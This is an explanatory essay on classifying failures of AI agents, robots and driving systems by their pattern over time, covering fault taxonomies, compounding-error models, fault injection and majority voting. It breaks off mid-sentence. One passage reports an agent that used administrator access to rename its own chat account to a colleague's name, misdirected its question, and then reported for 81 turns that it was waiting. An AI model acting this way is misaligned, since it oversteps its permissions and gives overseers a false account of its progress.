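# Classifying AI failures by their time structure in closed-loop systems

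## Closed loops and three patterns of failure over time

An AI system works in a closed loop when its actions change the situation it next observes and acts on. Robots, self-driving vehicles and software agents that write code or send messages all work this way. Over time, such a system can fail in at least three patterns. A one-off fault lasts for one step or a short while and is unrelated to earlier faults. A persistent bias pushes every step in the same direction, whatever the situation. A state-dependent failure occurs in some situations and not in others, so its timing depends on the path the system has taken. No standard taxonomy uses exactly these labels, and few researchers hold that one pattern explains everything. The patterns serve more as working assumptions. An engineer who expects isolated accidents will test and monitor a system differently from one who expects a constant bias.

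A room thermostat is a closed loop. It reads the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and a minute later reads a temperature that the heater has helped to set. One corrupted reading is a one-off fault. A sensor that reads two degrees low all day gives a persistent bias, and the room settles about two degrees too warm. A sensor that sticks only above 25 °C gives a state-dependent failure. People may not notice it all winter, because it appears only if the room gets that warm, which depends partly on the thermostat's earlier actions.

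A language-model agent is a language model that a surrounding program calls repeatedly, each time with the results of its last action. In each cycle, according to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the agent observes its environment, uses its memory to select an action, changes the environment by executing that action, and updates the memory. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells a run in which a mistake persisted through many cycles. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still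 waiting for a reply, and the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. Almost all of those 81 turns would look reasonable in isolation, since it is sensible to wait after asking a question.

A conventional test presents a fixed list of inputs and scores each answer separately, so a wrong answer doesn't change the next question. In a closed loop, each action helps determine the next input. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares robot runs in learned simulators with reference runs. Both start from corresponding conditions, with the same instruction and the same control policy (the mapping from observations to actions). The policy then chooses actions based on the observations in each run, so the two runs can drift apart.

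The two kinds of test can give opposite results. In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, Jia (2026) compressed a robot policy from 12 layers to 8, keeping 86% of its parameters. On 600 recorded trajectories, the smaller policy retained 0.996 of the original's accuracy in predicting the gripper and 1.000 in predicting the direction of movement. When both policies were run in a simulated task, putting an eggplant into a basket, the original succeeded in 40 of 72 attempts and the compressed policy in none. This is a single case, and Jia claims only that such failures exist.

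### State, trajectory, fault, error and failure

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the agent's memory or context (the text that the model receives at each call). *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) shows why the context belongs in the definition. In one experiment, a model computed MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a text, through a sequence of 196 tool calls, carrying four numbers from each call to the next. With the model's earlier reasoning left in its context, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer on one provider's servers were correct, and another 71 runs there produced no answer. When the reasoning was removed, the success rate fell sharply, although the model, the instructions and the input stayed the same.

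A trajectory, or run, is the sequence of states, observations and actions from the start of a task to its end.

The terms fault, error and failure come from dependable computing, the engineering field that studies whether people can justifiably trust a computer's service. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the definitions, which Wang, Wen and colleagues apply to agents. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. In the Alex Turner run, the fault is the decision to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory. The error is the false premise in the agent's context that Alex has received the question. The failure is the missing repository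 and server.

"Adjudged or hypothesized" is a deliberate hedge, and evidence from agent runs supports it. Wang, Wen and colleagues traced failed runs back to the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. Human annotators had already marked a decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. The earliest fault came before the marked step in 37 runs, coincided with it in 40 and came after it in 11. A language model did the tracing, and the study reports no check of the model's records against independent human annotation. Some of the disagreement would remain even with perfect annotation, because the step at which a wrong assumption enters a plan can differ from the step whose correction would have saved the run. The date assigned to a fault therefore depends partly on what the annotator was looking for.

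The chain from fault to failure can also break. A fault may lie dormant until some input activates it, and an error may disappear before it does harm, for instance when a program overwrites the wrong value. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) label errors step by step and note that a run with an error may still succeed if a later step offsets it. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz analyzed reports from 445 deployments of Sentry, an autonomous underwater vehicle. Something departed from the plan in 192 of them, but only 24 ended in an aborted mission. They call every such departure a "failure event". In the older vocabulary, many of these would count as errors, or as failures of a single component, because the mission still delivered its results.

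### The inheritance from dependable computing

A joint committee of two professional bodies began work on the classical definitions in 1980. A first synthesis appeared in 1985 and a book in 1992, and the 2004 paper extended both. In that paper, Avizienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, including whether a fault arises during development or in use, inside or outside the system, in hardware or in software, and with or without malice. These viewpoints would allow 256 combinations, of which they identify 31 as likely.

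The persistence viewpoint classifies faults by duration, as either permanent or transient. In the university lecture *Reliable Computing I*, Tahoori (2016) describes a permanent fault as continuously present, like a broken wire, and a transient fault as the result of a temporary environmental condition, like a cosmic ray that flips one bit of memory.

As a separate distinction, Avizienis and colleagues call a fault solid if its activation is reproducible and elusive if it is not systematically reproducible. An elusive fault may be present all the time but become active only under a rare combination of internal state and outside requests. They consider most development faults that remain in large and complex software to be elusive. Because an active elusive fault looks much like a passing physical disturbance, Avizienis and colleagues group the two together as intermittent faults. In their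 conference slides, *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell list the group's contents as "elusive permanent faults and transient faults".

Other authors use "intermittent" differently. Tahoori reserves it for faults that are present only occasionally, because the hardware is unstable or because the state of the hardware or software varies, for example with load. The lecture's examples include a loose connection and a bug in a little-used rounding routine. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) inject faults into the tools that agents call, and they use the word for failures that come and go in bursts. Tahoori's sense, in which a fault recurs under particular conditions, comes closest to state-dependent failure.

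| Pattern | Nearest classical term | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| One-off fault | Transient fault | "Transient" limits only how long the fault lasts. A series of brief faults with a common cause is transient, but its members are related to one another. |
| Persistent bias | Permanent, solid fault | A permanent fault can lie dormant for long periods, and its effects need not all point in the same direction. |
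| State-dependent failure | Intermittent fault in Tahoori's sense, or elusive permanent fault | A fault that appears every time in one known state is solid, yet the failures it causes are still state-dependent. |

The classical terms fit learned systems less well than they fit circuits. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so a defect in them is permanent in the classical sense, whether it causes errors in every action or one in ten thousand. The label "permanent" therefore does not distinguish a persistent bias from a state-dependent failure. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so a permanent weakness can produce errors that look like isolated accidents. Whether a failure counts as reproducible depends on what engineers know so far. A failure that seems random may turn out to depend on the state once someone identifies the condition that triggers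 it.

### Taxonomies by component and cause

Researchers today mostly classify agent failures by location or cause. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) identified 34 fault types in a sample of 385 faults from 13,602 bug reports and code changes in 40 open-source projects. They grouped these types into 14 categories under four headings that follow the architecture of an agent: reasoning and control, context and memory, tools and integration, and infrastructure. Of the 145 developers who answered their survey, 83.8% reported that the scheme covered the faults they had encountered. The scheme suits a developer deciding which module to repair, but none of its categories records how long a fault lasts or whether it returns.

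Other schemes resemble it in this respect. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts agent failures by whether they appear in a run's reasoning, control flow or action. Wang, Bai and colleagues use seven categories, such as planning error, false assumption and memory limitation. One of these, "history error accumulation", describes a development over time, but it is listed alongside the causes, and a single run can fall under several categories.

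The cause of a failure and its pattern over time can vary separately. *ComponentBench* (2026) tested agents that operate on-screen controls such as sliders, and 55.8% of the 8,864 failed runs ended in a loop of repeated actions. That share ranged only from about 48% to 67% across categories of cause, so knowing why an agent got stuck helps rather little in predicting whether it would repeat its actions.

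The same cause can produce failures with any of the three time patterns. Suppose an agent buys office supplies using a price-lookup tool that can return a wrong but well-formed number. If an overloaded server mixes up two replies once, the failure is one-off. If the tool leaves sales tax out of every price, the agent's budget has a persistent bias. If the tool errs only on discounted goods, the failure is state-dependent and will not appear in a run that involves no discounted goods. A cause-based taxonomy would put all three in one category, which would be "incorrect output" in the scheme of Iannillo and colleagues. The remedies differ, however, because repeating the request would fix the mixed-up reply but not the missing tax.

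Iannillo and colleagues avoid this confusion by recording time separately. Their fault-injection program has independent settings for what goes wrong, how long it persists and which calls it affects. Thierauf and Scheutz do something similar for robots. They classify failures along three dimensions: cause, effect and condition. The condition covers whether the failure is constant or intermittent, and which state of the robot or its surroundings it is associated with.

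The source of the reports strongly affects which pattern appears most common. Iannillo and colleagues classified 57,240 discussion threads from public repositories of agent tools. Among the 13,824 failures to which they could assign both a type and a persistence, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient. Thierauf and Scheutz, by contrast, found that most of Sentry's failure events were intermittent. The systems differ, and so do the reporting habits. Sentry's operators write a report after every dive, whereas developers open a thread mainly when a problem keeps coming back. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that their source over-represents persistent, reproducible faults. They treat the resulting mix as a stress test and don't claim that it reflects failure rates in operation.

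A definition can bias the count in the same way. *Aegis* (2025) covers 142 failed agent runs and counts only the first unsuccessful subtask in each. It excludes transient errors that the agent corrects without affecting the outcome, such as a mistyped command. This is reasonable for finding root causes, but the count can't be used to measure how common such errors are.

### The time pattern of a cause and of its effect

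A transient event can cause a fault that is present at every later step. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) studies random hardware faults that corrupt bits in a model's weights. The physical disturbance may last only an instant, but every later call to the model uses the corrupted weights.

The lasting part can also be outside the hardware. Wang, Bai and colleagues give the example of a web agent that meets a slow page and a passing pop-up banner. The agent proceeds as if it had reached one person's profile while the browser still shows another's, and it applies its next actions to the wrong page. The banner's trace remains in the agent's context after the banner has gone. Similarly, in the MD5 experiment, a single wrongly copied number corrupts the values that follow. To separate the fresh, or root, error from the cascade errors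 it caused, Pai and Xian inserted that one slip into the true algorithm and computed the resulting answer.

A constant cause can also have a state-dependent effect. On Sentry's dive 510, the crew had mounted a methane sensor on the outside of the vehicle, where it caused uneven drag. The sensor was there for the entire dive but caused control problems only at speeds above 0.6 meters per second. The operators kept later surveys at or below that speed, which let them avoid the problems without removing the sensor.

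The length of a failure, whether a single incident or a long stretch of wrong behavior, is therefore weak evidence of how long its cause lasts. Failures can also continue after a disturbance ends, so engineers also need to know a system's recoverability, the probability that it will still complete the task from a given state once the disturbance is over.

### Persistence within a run and across runs

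"Persistent" can mean that a deviation continues from step to step within one run, or that it returns whenever the system repeats the task. A persistent bias is persistent in the first sense.

Pai and Xian found a failure that shows the difference between the two meanings. The MD5 procedure has 64 rounds, and in seven long runs the model jumped from round 39 to round 48, skipping the same eight rounds each time. None of the successful runs contained this jump. Someone who examined only one of the seven runs might call the lapse a one-off fault, but its recurrence at the same place makes unrelated accidents an unlikely explanation. A couple of runs also skipped rounds 24 to 31, the corresponding block of eight in an earlier quarter of the procedure. Seven runs are a small sample, and they show where the lapse occurs better than why, but it looks state-dependent, since it seems to depend on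 the model's place in the procedure.

The web agent with the pop-up banner may well be the reverse case. Its mistaken premise can last for the rest of the run, but a new run starts with a fresh context, and the banner may not appear again. More generally, a bias in the model's weights will tend to persist both within a run and across runs, because every run uses the same weights. A bias that comes from a wrong note in the agent's memory lasts only as long as the note, which can be a long time if the agent keeps its memory between tasks.

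### A toy loop

A one-line equation captures the bare structure of a closed loop with a fault in it:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w(t)

Here t counts the steps, and x(t) is the deviation from the desired path at step t, such as the number of degrees by which a room differs from its thermostat's setting. The factor a is how much of the deviation remains after the system responds at each step, so a = 0.8 leaves four fifths of it. The term w(t) is the amount that the fault adds to the deviation during step t, and it is zero when no fault is active. The equation reduces the whole state to one number, which suits a room temperature much better than a language-model agent, whose distance from the desired path has no obvious unit.

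## The view that failures are isolated accidents

On this view, every step of a task carries a small chance of a slip, and a slip at one step doesn't change the chance of a slip at another. Long tasks fail more often than short ones because they have more steps. Slips may well have causes, but those causes occur at random. If so, one number per system, the chance of a slip per step, is enough to predict how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Engineers can then try to lower that number without first finding the mechanism behind each failure.

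The deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun applied the idea to language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), he argues that each token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones, so the chance of staying inside it falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. This assumes that the errors are independent, which LeCun calls "a very strong assumption". Computer Weekly's *DeepMind founder warns of compounding AI agent errors* (2025) quotes Demis Hassabis making a similar point about planning, that a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps "compounds like compound interest".

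The damage an error causes depends on how the loop responds to it. Its effects can fade over time, or it can end the task immediately.

### A single shock in the toy loop

If the system x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w(t) starts on its desired path, and w is 1 for a single step and 0 at all others, the shock produces a deviation of 1. Each later step multiplies that deviation by a, so after n more steps it is a^n.

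With a = 0.9, the deviation shrinks to 0.35 after ten steps and falls below 0.01 after 44. The deviations add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so a one-step fault does as much total harm as a deviation of 1 that lasts ten steps. If such shocks occur once in a thousand steps on average, the system still spends more than 95% of its time within 0.01 of the desired path.

With a = 1, the deviation never fades, and the sum grows by 1 at every step. One example is a robot that tracks its position by adding up its wheel turns. One misread turn shifts every later estimate by the same amount until the robot sees a landmark and corrects its estimate.

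The equation is linear, so the effects of several shocks add up. The accidents are isolated because an early shock does not change the size or likelihood of a later one.

### Slips that end the task

Some slips leave nothing to correct. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file it needs has failed, however well it performs afterwards. If each step carries a chance p of such a slip, independently of the others, the chance of getting through T steps is

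(1 − p)^T

For p = 1%, this gives 90% for ten steps, 37% for a hundred and about 0.004% for a thousand. Over the 5,000 steps Hassabis mentioned, it gives less than one in a billion billion.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) draws an optimistic conclusion from the formula by solving it for task length. A system with an error rate of p per step succeeds with probability s on tasks of ln(s)/ln(1 − p) steps. The success rate falls to one half at about 69 steps when p = 1%, and at about 693 steps when p = 0.1%. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the feasible task about ten times as long, even though the improvement looks marginal on a test of single steps.

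Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists its assumptions that the chance of an error is the same at every step, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable. The last assumption is the easiest to violate. If a program checks each step and rejects invalid ones, the system can go back and try again. Miranda therefore proposes to test the formula against a rival model in which a system that has made an error has some chance of recovering at each step.

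*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tests the formula on 23,392 runs by ten language models. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 0.758^4, or 33%, but the model completed only 22.2%. The shortfall could arise because errors cluster within a run or because each step of the longer tasks is harder. The average over all ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, then rose to 52.1% on the longest. A constant chance of error at each step can't produce a rise, so the groups of tasks must differ in something besides length. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

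### Ord's half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the view its most developed form in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), using data that the evaluation group METR had published earlier that year. METR had run AI agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning, and measured each task's length by how long people took to complete it. From the results, it estimated each agent's time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

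Ord's proposal is that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far, is always the same. The minutes here are minutes of human work on the task, whatever the agent's own speed. If T50 is the time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T50)

This is the formula for independent slips, with task length measured in minutes instead of steps. The time horizon becomes a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks should succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

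The model also implies that the task length at which an agent succeeds with probability q is ln(q)/ln(0.5) times T50. For q = 80%, the factor is 0.32. An agent with a one-hour half-life would reach 80% on tasks of about 19 minutes, 90% on tasks of nine minutes, and 99% on tasks of 52 seconds. The best agent in METR's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise in the estimates.

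Ord's rationale is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, all of which must succeed. If the subtasks are equally long and carry equal, independent risks, the exponential curve follows. The subtasks can also differ in length, as long as the chance of completing any stretch of work depends only on its total length. One 60-minute task is then as risky as six 10-minute tasks, or as a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute ones. This explains why an agent with a time horizon of one day can't simply do a day's work twice. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord also takes the fit as indirect evidence that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

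The evidence for the model was suggestive at best. Ord compared exponential curves with METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well overall as METR's own curves, better for some agents and worse for others. Ord preferred the exponential as the simpler assumption because it has one adjustable parameter, while METR's curves have two. Ord made no formal statistical comparison, and left open whether the pattern would hold on other tasks, since METR's could all be scored automatically, involved no other agents and put few limits on resources.

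Human results fitted the model less well. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and on more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, where a constant hazard rate implies about 6%. This may be because people are better at repairing their mistakes, but the curve also pools people of differing ability, and a mixture of exponential curves falls more slowly than a single one. Ord notes that the same could happen with agents if some tasks are riskier per minute than others. The overall curve then wouldn't be exponential even if each task had a constant hazard rate, so its shape can neither establish nor refute the model.

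The 50% and 80% horizons had been growing at almost the same pace, doubling every 212 and 213 days, but this doesn't favor the model's constant hazard rate over a changing one. A constant hazard rate that halves every seven months would have this effect. The version of the essay on the website of the research group Forethought, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), adds that any other hazard rate would too, if progress lowered it by the same factor at every point in a task. In February 2026, Ord revised the model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting from a newer analysis of METR's data that the hazard rate probably falls as a task proceeds.

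### Brief faults in simulated driving

Success rates show only that runs failed. Fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause a fault and observe the effects, can show what an isolated accident does to a closed loop. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes DriveFI, a tool that corrupts a driving system while it controls a simulated car. The researchers applied it to two industrial systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0, and counted a hazard whenever the car came within a meter of an obstacle in its path or left its lane.

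DriveFI can imitate a hardware fault by flipping one or two random bits in the result of an instruction on the graphics processor. It can also overwrite the output of a software module, such as the throttle command or the distance to an obstacle. The false value may be random or fixed in advance, for example full braking, and may last for one scene (a single camera frame) or 10 to 100 consecutive scenes. In these experiments, the faults occurred at random times. In a further set, called Bayesian fault injection, a statistical model selected the fault and the scene together.

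Jha and colleagues injected about 5,000 random faults over several weeks, and none caused a hazard. Of the 2,400 faults they injected into the graphics processor, 1.9% silently altered a command to the throttle, brakes or steering, and the car stayed safe every time. Another 7.35% made the software crash or hang, which they expect backup systems to handle.

The driving systems absorbed the faults partly because they recompute their commands many times a second from fresh sensor data, so a wrong value has little time to take effect. They also combine several sensors and smooth their commands, and in most scenes there is nothing nearby to hit. This corresponds to the toy loop with *a* below 1. When DriveFI corrupted the throttle for 30 scenes in a row, the car sped up and then braked until it had undone the effect. In another run, the same fault came too late for the car to stop.

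For Bayesian fault injection, Jha and colleagues trained a network of conditional probabilities on runs with and without faults. Given a scene from a fault-free run, the network estimated how the car would be moving a moment later if one variable took a false value. They calculated the car's stopping distance from that estimate. They called a fault critical if the car had room to stop without the fault but not with it.

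They searched three Apollo scenarios this way. Each had 98,400 possible faults (2,400 scenes times 41 types of single-scene fault), which would have taken 615 days to simulate. In under four hours, the network picked out 561 critical faults across the three scenarios. When the team simulated those, 460 (82%) caused hazards, nearly all of them accidents involving a pedestrian.

The 460 dangerous faults belonged to 68 of the 7,200 scenes. In these scenes, the car was typically detecting a pedestrian for the first time, starting to brake, or turning with no vehicle ahead to follow. In one highway example, another vehicle changed lanes in front of the car and cut the car's safety margin from 20 meters to 2. A jump in the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment led to a crash.

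The random injections support the view that failures are isolated accidents, since a working control loop absorbed almost every brief fault. The 68 scenes count against it, because they show that whether a fault does harm depends on when it occurs. The contrast between no hazards and 82% exaggerates the role of timing, since the network chose the type of fault as well as the moment. The count of scenes is better evidence, because the same 41 types of fault were available in every scene and the network found no critical fault in more than 99% of scenes. It may have missed some, as the team simulated only the faults the network selected.

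A defender of the view could reply that accidents are still rare and unrelated if random faults cause harm only in critical scenes, which are rare. If a fault strikes a given scene with probability p, and a fraction q of scenes are critical, the rate of harm is at most about p·q per scene, and the formula for independent slips applies with that smaller number. But q varied widely between the scenarios, from zero where all the other vehicles kept to another lane to 0.88% in the second scenario and 1.96% in the third. An accident rate measured on one kind of road is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, even if the hardware is equally reliable on both.

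Timing matters less when a fault stays in place, as a corrupted weight does. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in the weights of the neural network behind openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Random flips had almost no effect. The car got too close to the vehicle ahead in 0.5% of simulated runs and left its lane in 1%, compared with 0% and 1% without a fault. When the team chose the bits for their effect on driving but picked the moment at random, the figures rose to 31% and 68%. Choosing a dangerous moment as well raised them to 42% and 76%. The gain from timing is modest, plausibly because a corrupted weight is still there when a dangerous moment comes. The random moments also came from a part of the drive when the car was already moving fast and close to the vehicle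 ahead, which narrows the difference further.

### Retries and majority votes

If slips are independent, a second attempt at a step is a fresh draw, and the same slip is unlikely to happen twice. Take again the task of 100 steps with a 1% chance of a slip at each, which succeeds 37% of the time. Suppose that the system asks the model three times at every step and follows the majority. In the worst case, where all wrong answers agree with one another, the vote fails if at least two of the three are wrong. The probability of that is

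3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003

Over 100 steps, the chance of success rises to 97%. Using the same tripled effort for three complete runs gives a 75% chance that at least one succeeds, and the system must then identify which one. Correcting at each step works better because it catches an error before it ruins the rest of the run.

In a closed loop, it also matters whether an agent makes its repeated attempts before or after it acts. It can draft an email three times and send the version that wins the vote. But if it sends the wrong email and tries again, it starts from a different state, because somebody has already read the first one.

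Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting on a far larger scale. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made separate calls to a language model for each move and kept sampling answers until one of them led every other by k votes. If the correct answer has a single rival, it wins with probability

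1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

At p = 1%, a lead of three votes per move would give about a one-in-three chance of completing the whole puzzle, and a lead of four would give about 99%. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting remains practical on very long tasks. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that erred on the order of once in a thousand short answers, and it completed the puzzle without an error.

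They also checked whether the errors were independent. In two separate passes over the same 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. This is consistent with independence, though a sample of this size could easily miss rare, hard steps. In the full run, a few steps were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding overlong or badly formatted answers reduced the number of steps at which the first two votes were both wrong.

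MAKER shows that engineers can make slips nearly independent, but not that slips usually are. Each call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no record of the earlier reasoning, so a confused answer could affect later steps only by winning a vote. An ordinary agent keeps its whole history in its context, and few tasks outside puzzles have a known strategy and a single correct next move.

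Voting fails when the model is usually wrong about a particular step. If each answer is wrong 60% of the time in the same way, the majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, and adding more votes raises the error rate further. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long chains of reasoning, describes the result as a bottleneck, where a single step of this kind makes success on the whole task practically impossible, however reliable the model is at the other steps.

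Retrying whole runs has a similar limit. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of METR's repeated runs, in which an agent attempts the same task several times. In 83% of these sets of attempts, all succeeded or all failed, whereas independent runs would have agreed about 60% of the time. Much of an agent's failure rate therefore comes from tasks that it fails every time. In the extreme case, an agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half has an average success rate of 50%. Someone who assumed its failures were independent accidents would expect three attempts per task to raise that rate to 88%, but it would stay at 50%.

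## The view that failures come from a constant bias

Voting and retrying help only if a system's errors differ from one attempt to the next. A second working assumption is that the errors are mostly the same, because the system is wrong in the same direction every time. For example, a price-lookup tool might leave sales tax out of every price. A programmer who notices the omission can correct every total with one line of code.

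In the strongest version of this view, such failures are predictable and easy to remove. Engineers can measure a constant bias from past steps because random errors average out and the bias doesn't. Suppose the bias is 0.1 per step and the random errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The average error over 400 steps then has a standard error of 0.05, which is just small enough to detect the bias, and 2,500 steps reduce it to 0.02. Engineers can then correct all later steps by subtracting the measured bias.

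Instrument calibration assumes that errors come from a constant bias. In AI safety, the concern that a system will consistently pursue a goal its makers didn't intend has a similar form. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) treats this as a bias in the statistical sense.

### A constant offset in the toy loop

Let the fault add 0.1 at every step, so that x(t+1) = a·x(t) + 0.1, and start the system on its desired path. With a = 0.9, the deviation after t steps is

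x(t) = 1 − 0.9^t

The deviation reaches 0.65 after ten steps and settles at 1.0, where the loop removes a tenth of the deviation at each step and the fault adds the same amount. Over the first 100 steps, the deviations add up to about 91, compared with 1 for a single shock of 0.1.

With a = 1, nothing removes the deviation, so it grows linearly, reaching 10 after 100 steps and 20 after 200. The sum grows with the square of time, from 505 after 100 steps to 2,010 after 200.

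If the task fails once the deviation passes 1.5, the system with a = 0.9 never fails, while the system with a = 1 fails at step 16 in every run. The second system's chance of failure is zero for the first 15 steps and one at step 16, so it can't be described by a single chance of failure per step, as independent accidents could be.

### Integral action

Control engineers have a standard remedy that doesn't require them to know the size of the offset. In integral action, the controller keeps a running total of past deviations and pushes against the deviation in proportion to that total:

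x(t+1) = a·x(t) + 0.1 − k·I(t)

Here I(t) is the sum of all deviations before step t, and k sets the strength of the correction. While the deviation is positive, the sum grows, and the correction grows with it. The system can settle only when the sum stops changing, which requires a deviation of zero. At that point k·I equals 0.1, so the correction cancels the fault. Cruise control can hold a car's speed on a long hill this way.

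With a = 0.9 and k = 0.0025, the deviation peaks at about 0.75 around step 20 and falls to 0.06 by step 100. The deviations add up to 40 over an unlimited run, whereas without the correction their sum keeps growing by about 1 per step. A stronger correction works faster but can overshoot. In this loop, any k above 0.1 produces swings that grow without limit. With a = 1, every positive k produces such swings, so the controller must also respond directly to the current deviation.

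Integral action corrects only the deviation that the controller measures. In a thermostat, it can cancel the effect of a steady draft from a window but not the offset of a sensor that reads two degrees low. A fixed correction also does not remove every lasting error. Jia found that an offset correction did not fix the compressed robot policy.

### A sensor offset in robot manipulation

Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, measured how a sensor offset affects robot policies learned from human demonstrations. In simulation, the policies had to fit a nut onto a peg or pick up a can and place it elsewhere. Each task had 200 demonstrations, and Malili added random noise to the object's recorded position, a common way to prepare a policy for imperfect sensors.

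A policy trained in this way learns to discount the reading. Human demonstrators steer toward the object, so the position of the arm in a demonstration already hints at where the object is. The policy combines this hint with the reading and gives the reading a weight of

α = V / (V + s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the sensor noise and V is the variance of the error in the policy's guess from its other inputs. With 12 mm of noise on the can task, α was about 0.25 for diffusion policies, which generate actions by refining random noise step by step. If the reading shifts by 10 mm while the arm stays where a demonstrator left it, such a policy responds as if the can had moved only 2.5 mm. This looks like protection against a bad sensor.

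In a closed loop, the policy itself moves the arm, so the arm's position reflects the policy's own earlier estimates. As a simplified picture, suppose that the policy starts each update from its last estimate and moves a quarter of the way toward the reading. If every reading is off by 10 mm, the error in the estimate follows

e(t+1) = 0.75·e(t) + 2.5

This is the toy loop with a constant offset, and it settles at 2.5/(1 − 0.75) = 10 mm, the full size of the sensor error. A stronger discount would only make the estimate take longer to reach that value.

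Malili's own argument doesn't depend on this picture. Until the gripper touches the object, a policy whose readings are all shifted by 10 mm receives exactly the inputs it would get from accurate readings if the object were 10 mm from its actual position, so it has to respond the same way in both cases. Fast noise is different because each reading has its own error. Averaging four independent readings halves the typical error, but averaging doesn't reduce an offset that all the readings share.

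The measurements mostly agree with the argument. Malili tested 24 noise-trained policies with offsets of 10 mm and recorded how far the robot's aim moved, relative to a policy trained on clean readings. In all 24, the aim moved by more than a fraction α of the offset. Fifteen policies were competent enough, and had an α far enough from 1, to give a clear test. Eight followed the offset almost fully (at least 80%), and seven followed it partly. Malili had registered a prediction that all would follow it fully, so the result was mixed.

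Half of the policies used a plain feedforward network instead of a diffusion model. For these, Malili also moved the real object by 10 mm, and the aim shifted by nearly the same amount as under the sensor offset, with a correlation of 0.94 across 16 policies. Three feedforward policies had only partly followed the offset, but they also followed the real object only 60% to 81% of the way, so they responded weakly to any change in position rather than resisting the sensor error. Malili didn't test the diffusion policies this way, and four of them may have kept some real protection against the offset.

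Training on noise also lowered success when readings were perfect. Diffusion policies trained on clean data then succeeded in every attempt at the can task, while those trained with 6, 12 and 24 mm of noise succeeded in 88%, 65% and 22%. The policies trained on clean data also already averaged out fast noise, plausibly because each policy carries out eight planned movements before it takes a new reading.

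These results partly support the view, since a constant offset had a predictable effect and subtracting it from the readings would remove the cause. But someone must first discover the offset using a reference outside the loop, such as an object at a known position. The offset was also constant because Malili made it constant. Real perception errors depend on the viewpoint, the object's pose and what blocks the camera's view, so a correction that is right at the start of a movement may be wrong by the end.

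### Bias across repeated runs

A language-model agent's errors have no natural unit like the millimeter, so researchers often look for bias by running the same task several times. If failures are random, some runs should succeed. The measure pass^k is the probability that k separate runs of a task all succeed.

Two agents can each have an average success rate of 50% and still differ in this respect. If the first has a 50% chance on every task, its pass^2 is 25%. If the second always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, its pass^2 is 50%. Zhao, who also uses pass^2 to study how the risk of failure changes within a run, treats these as the two limiting cases. For independent runs of each task, the general rule is

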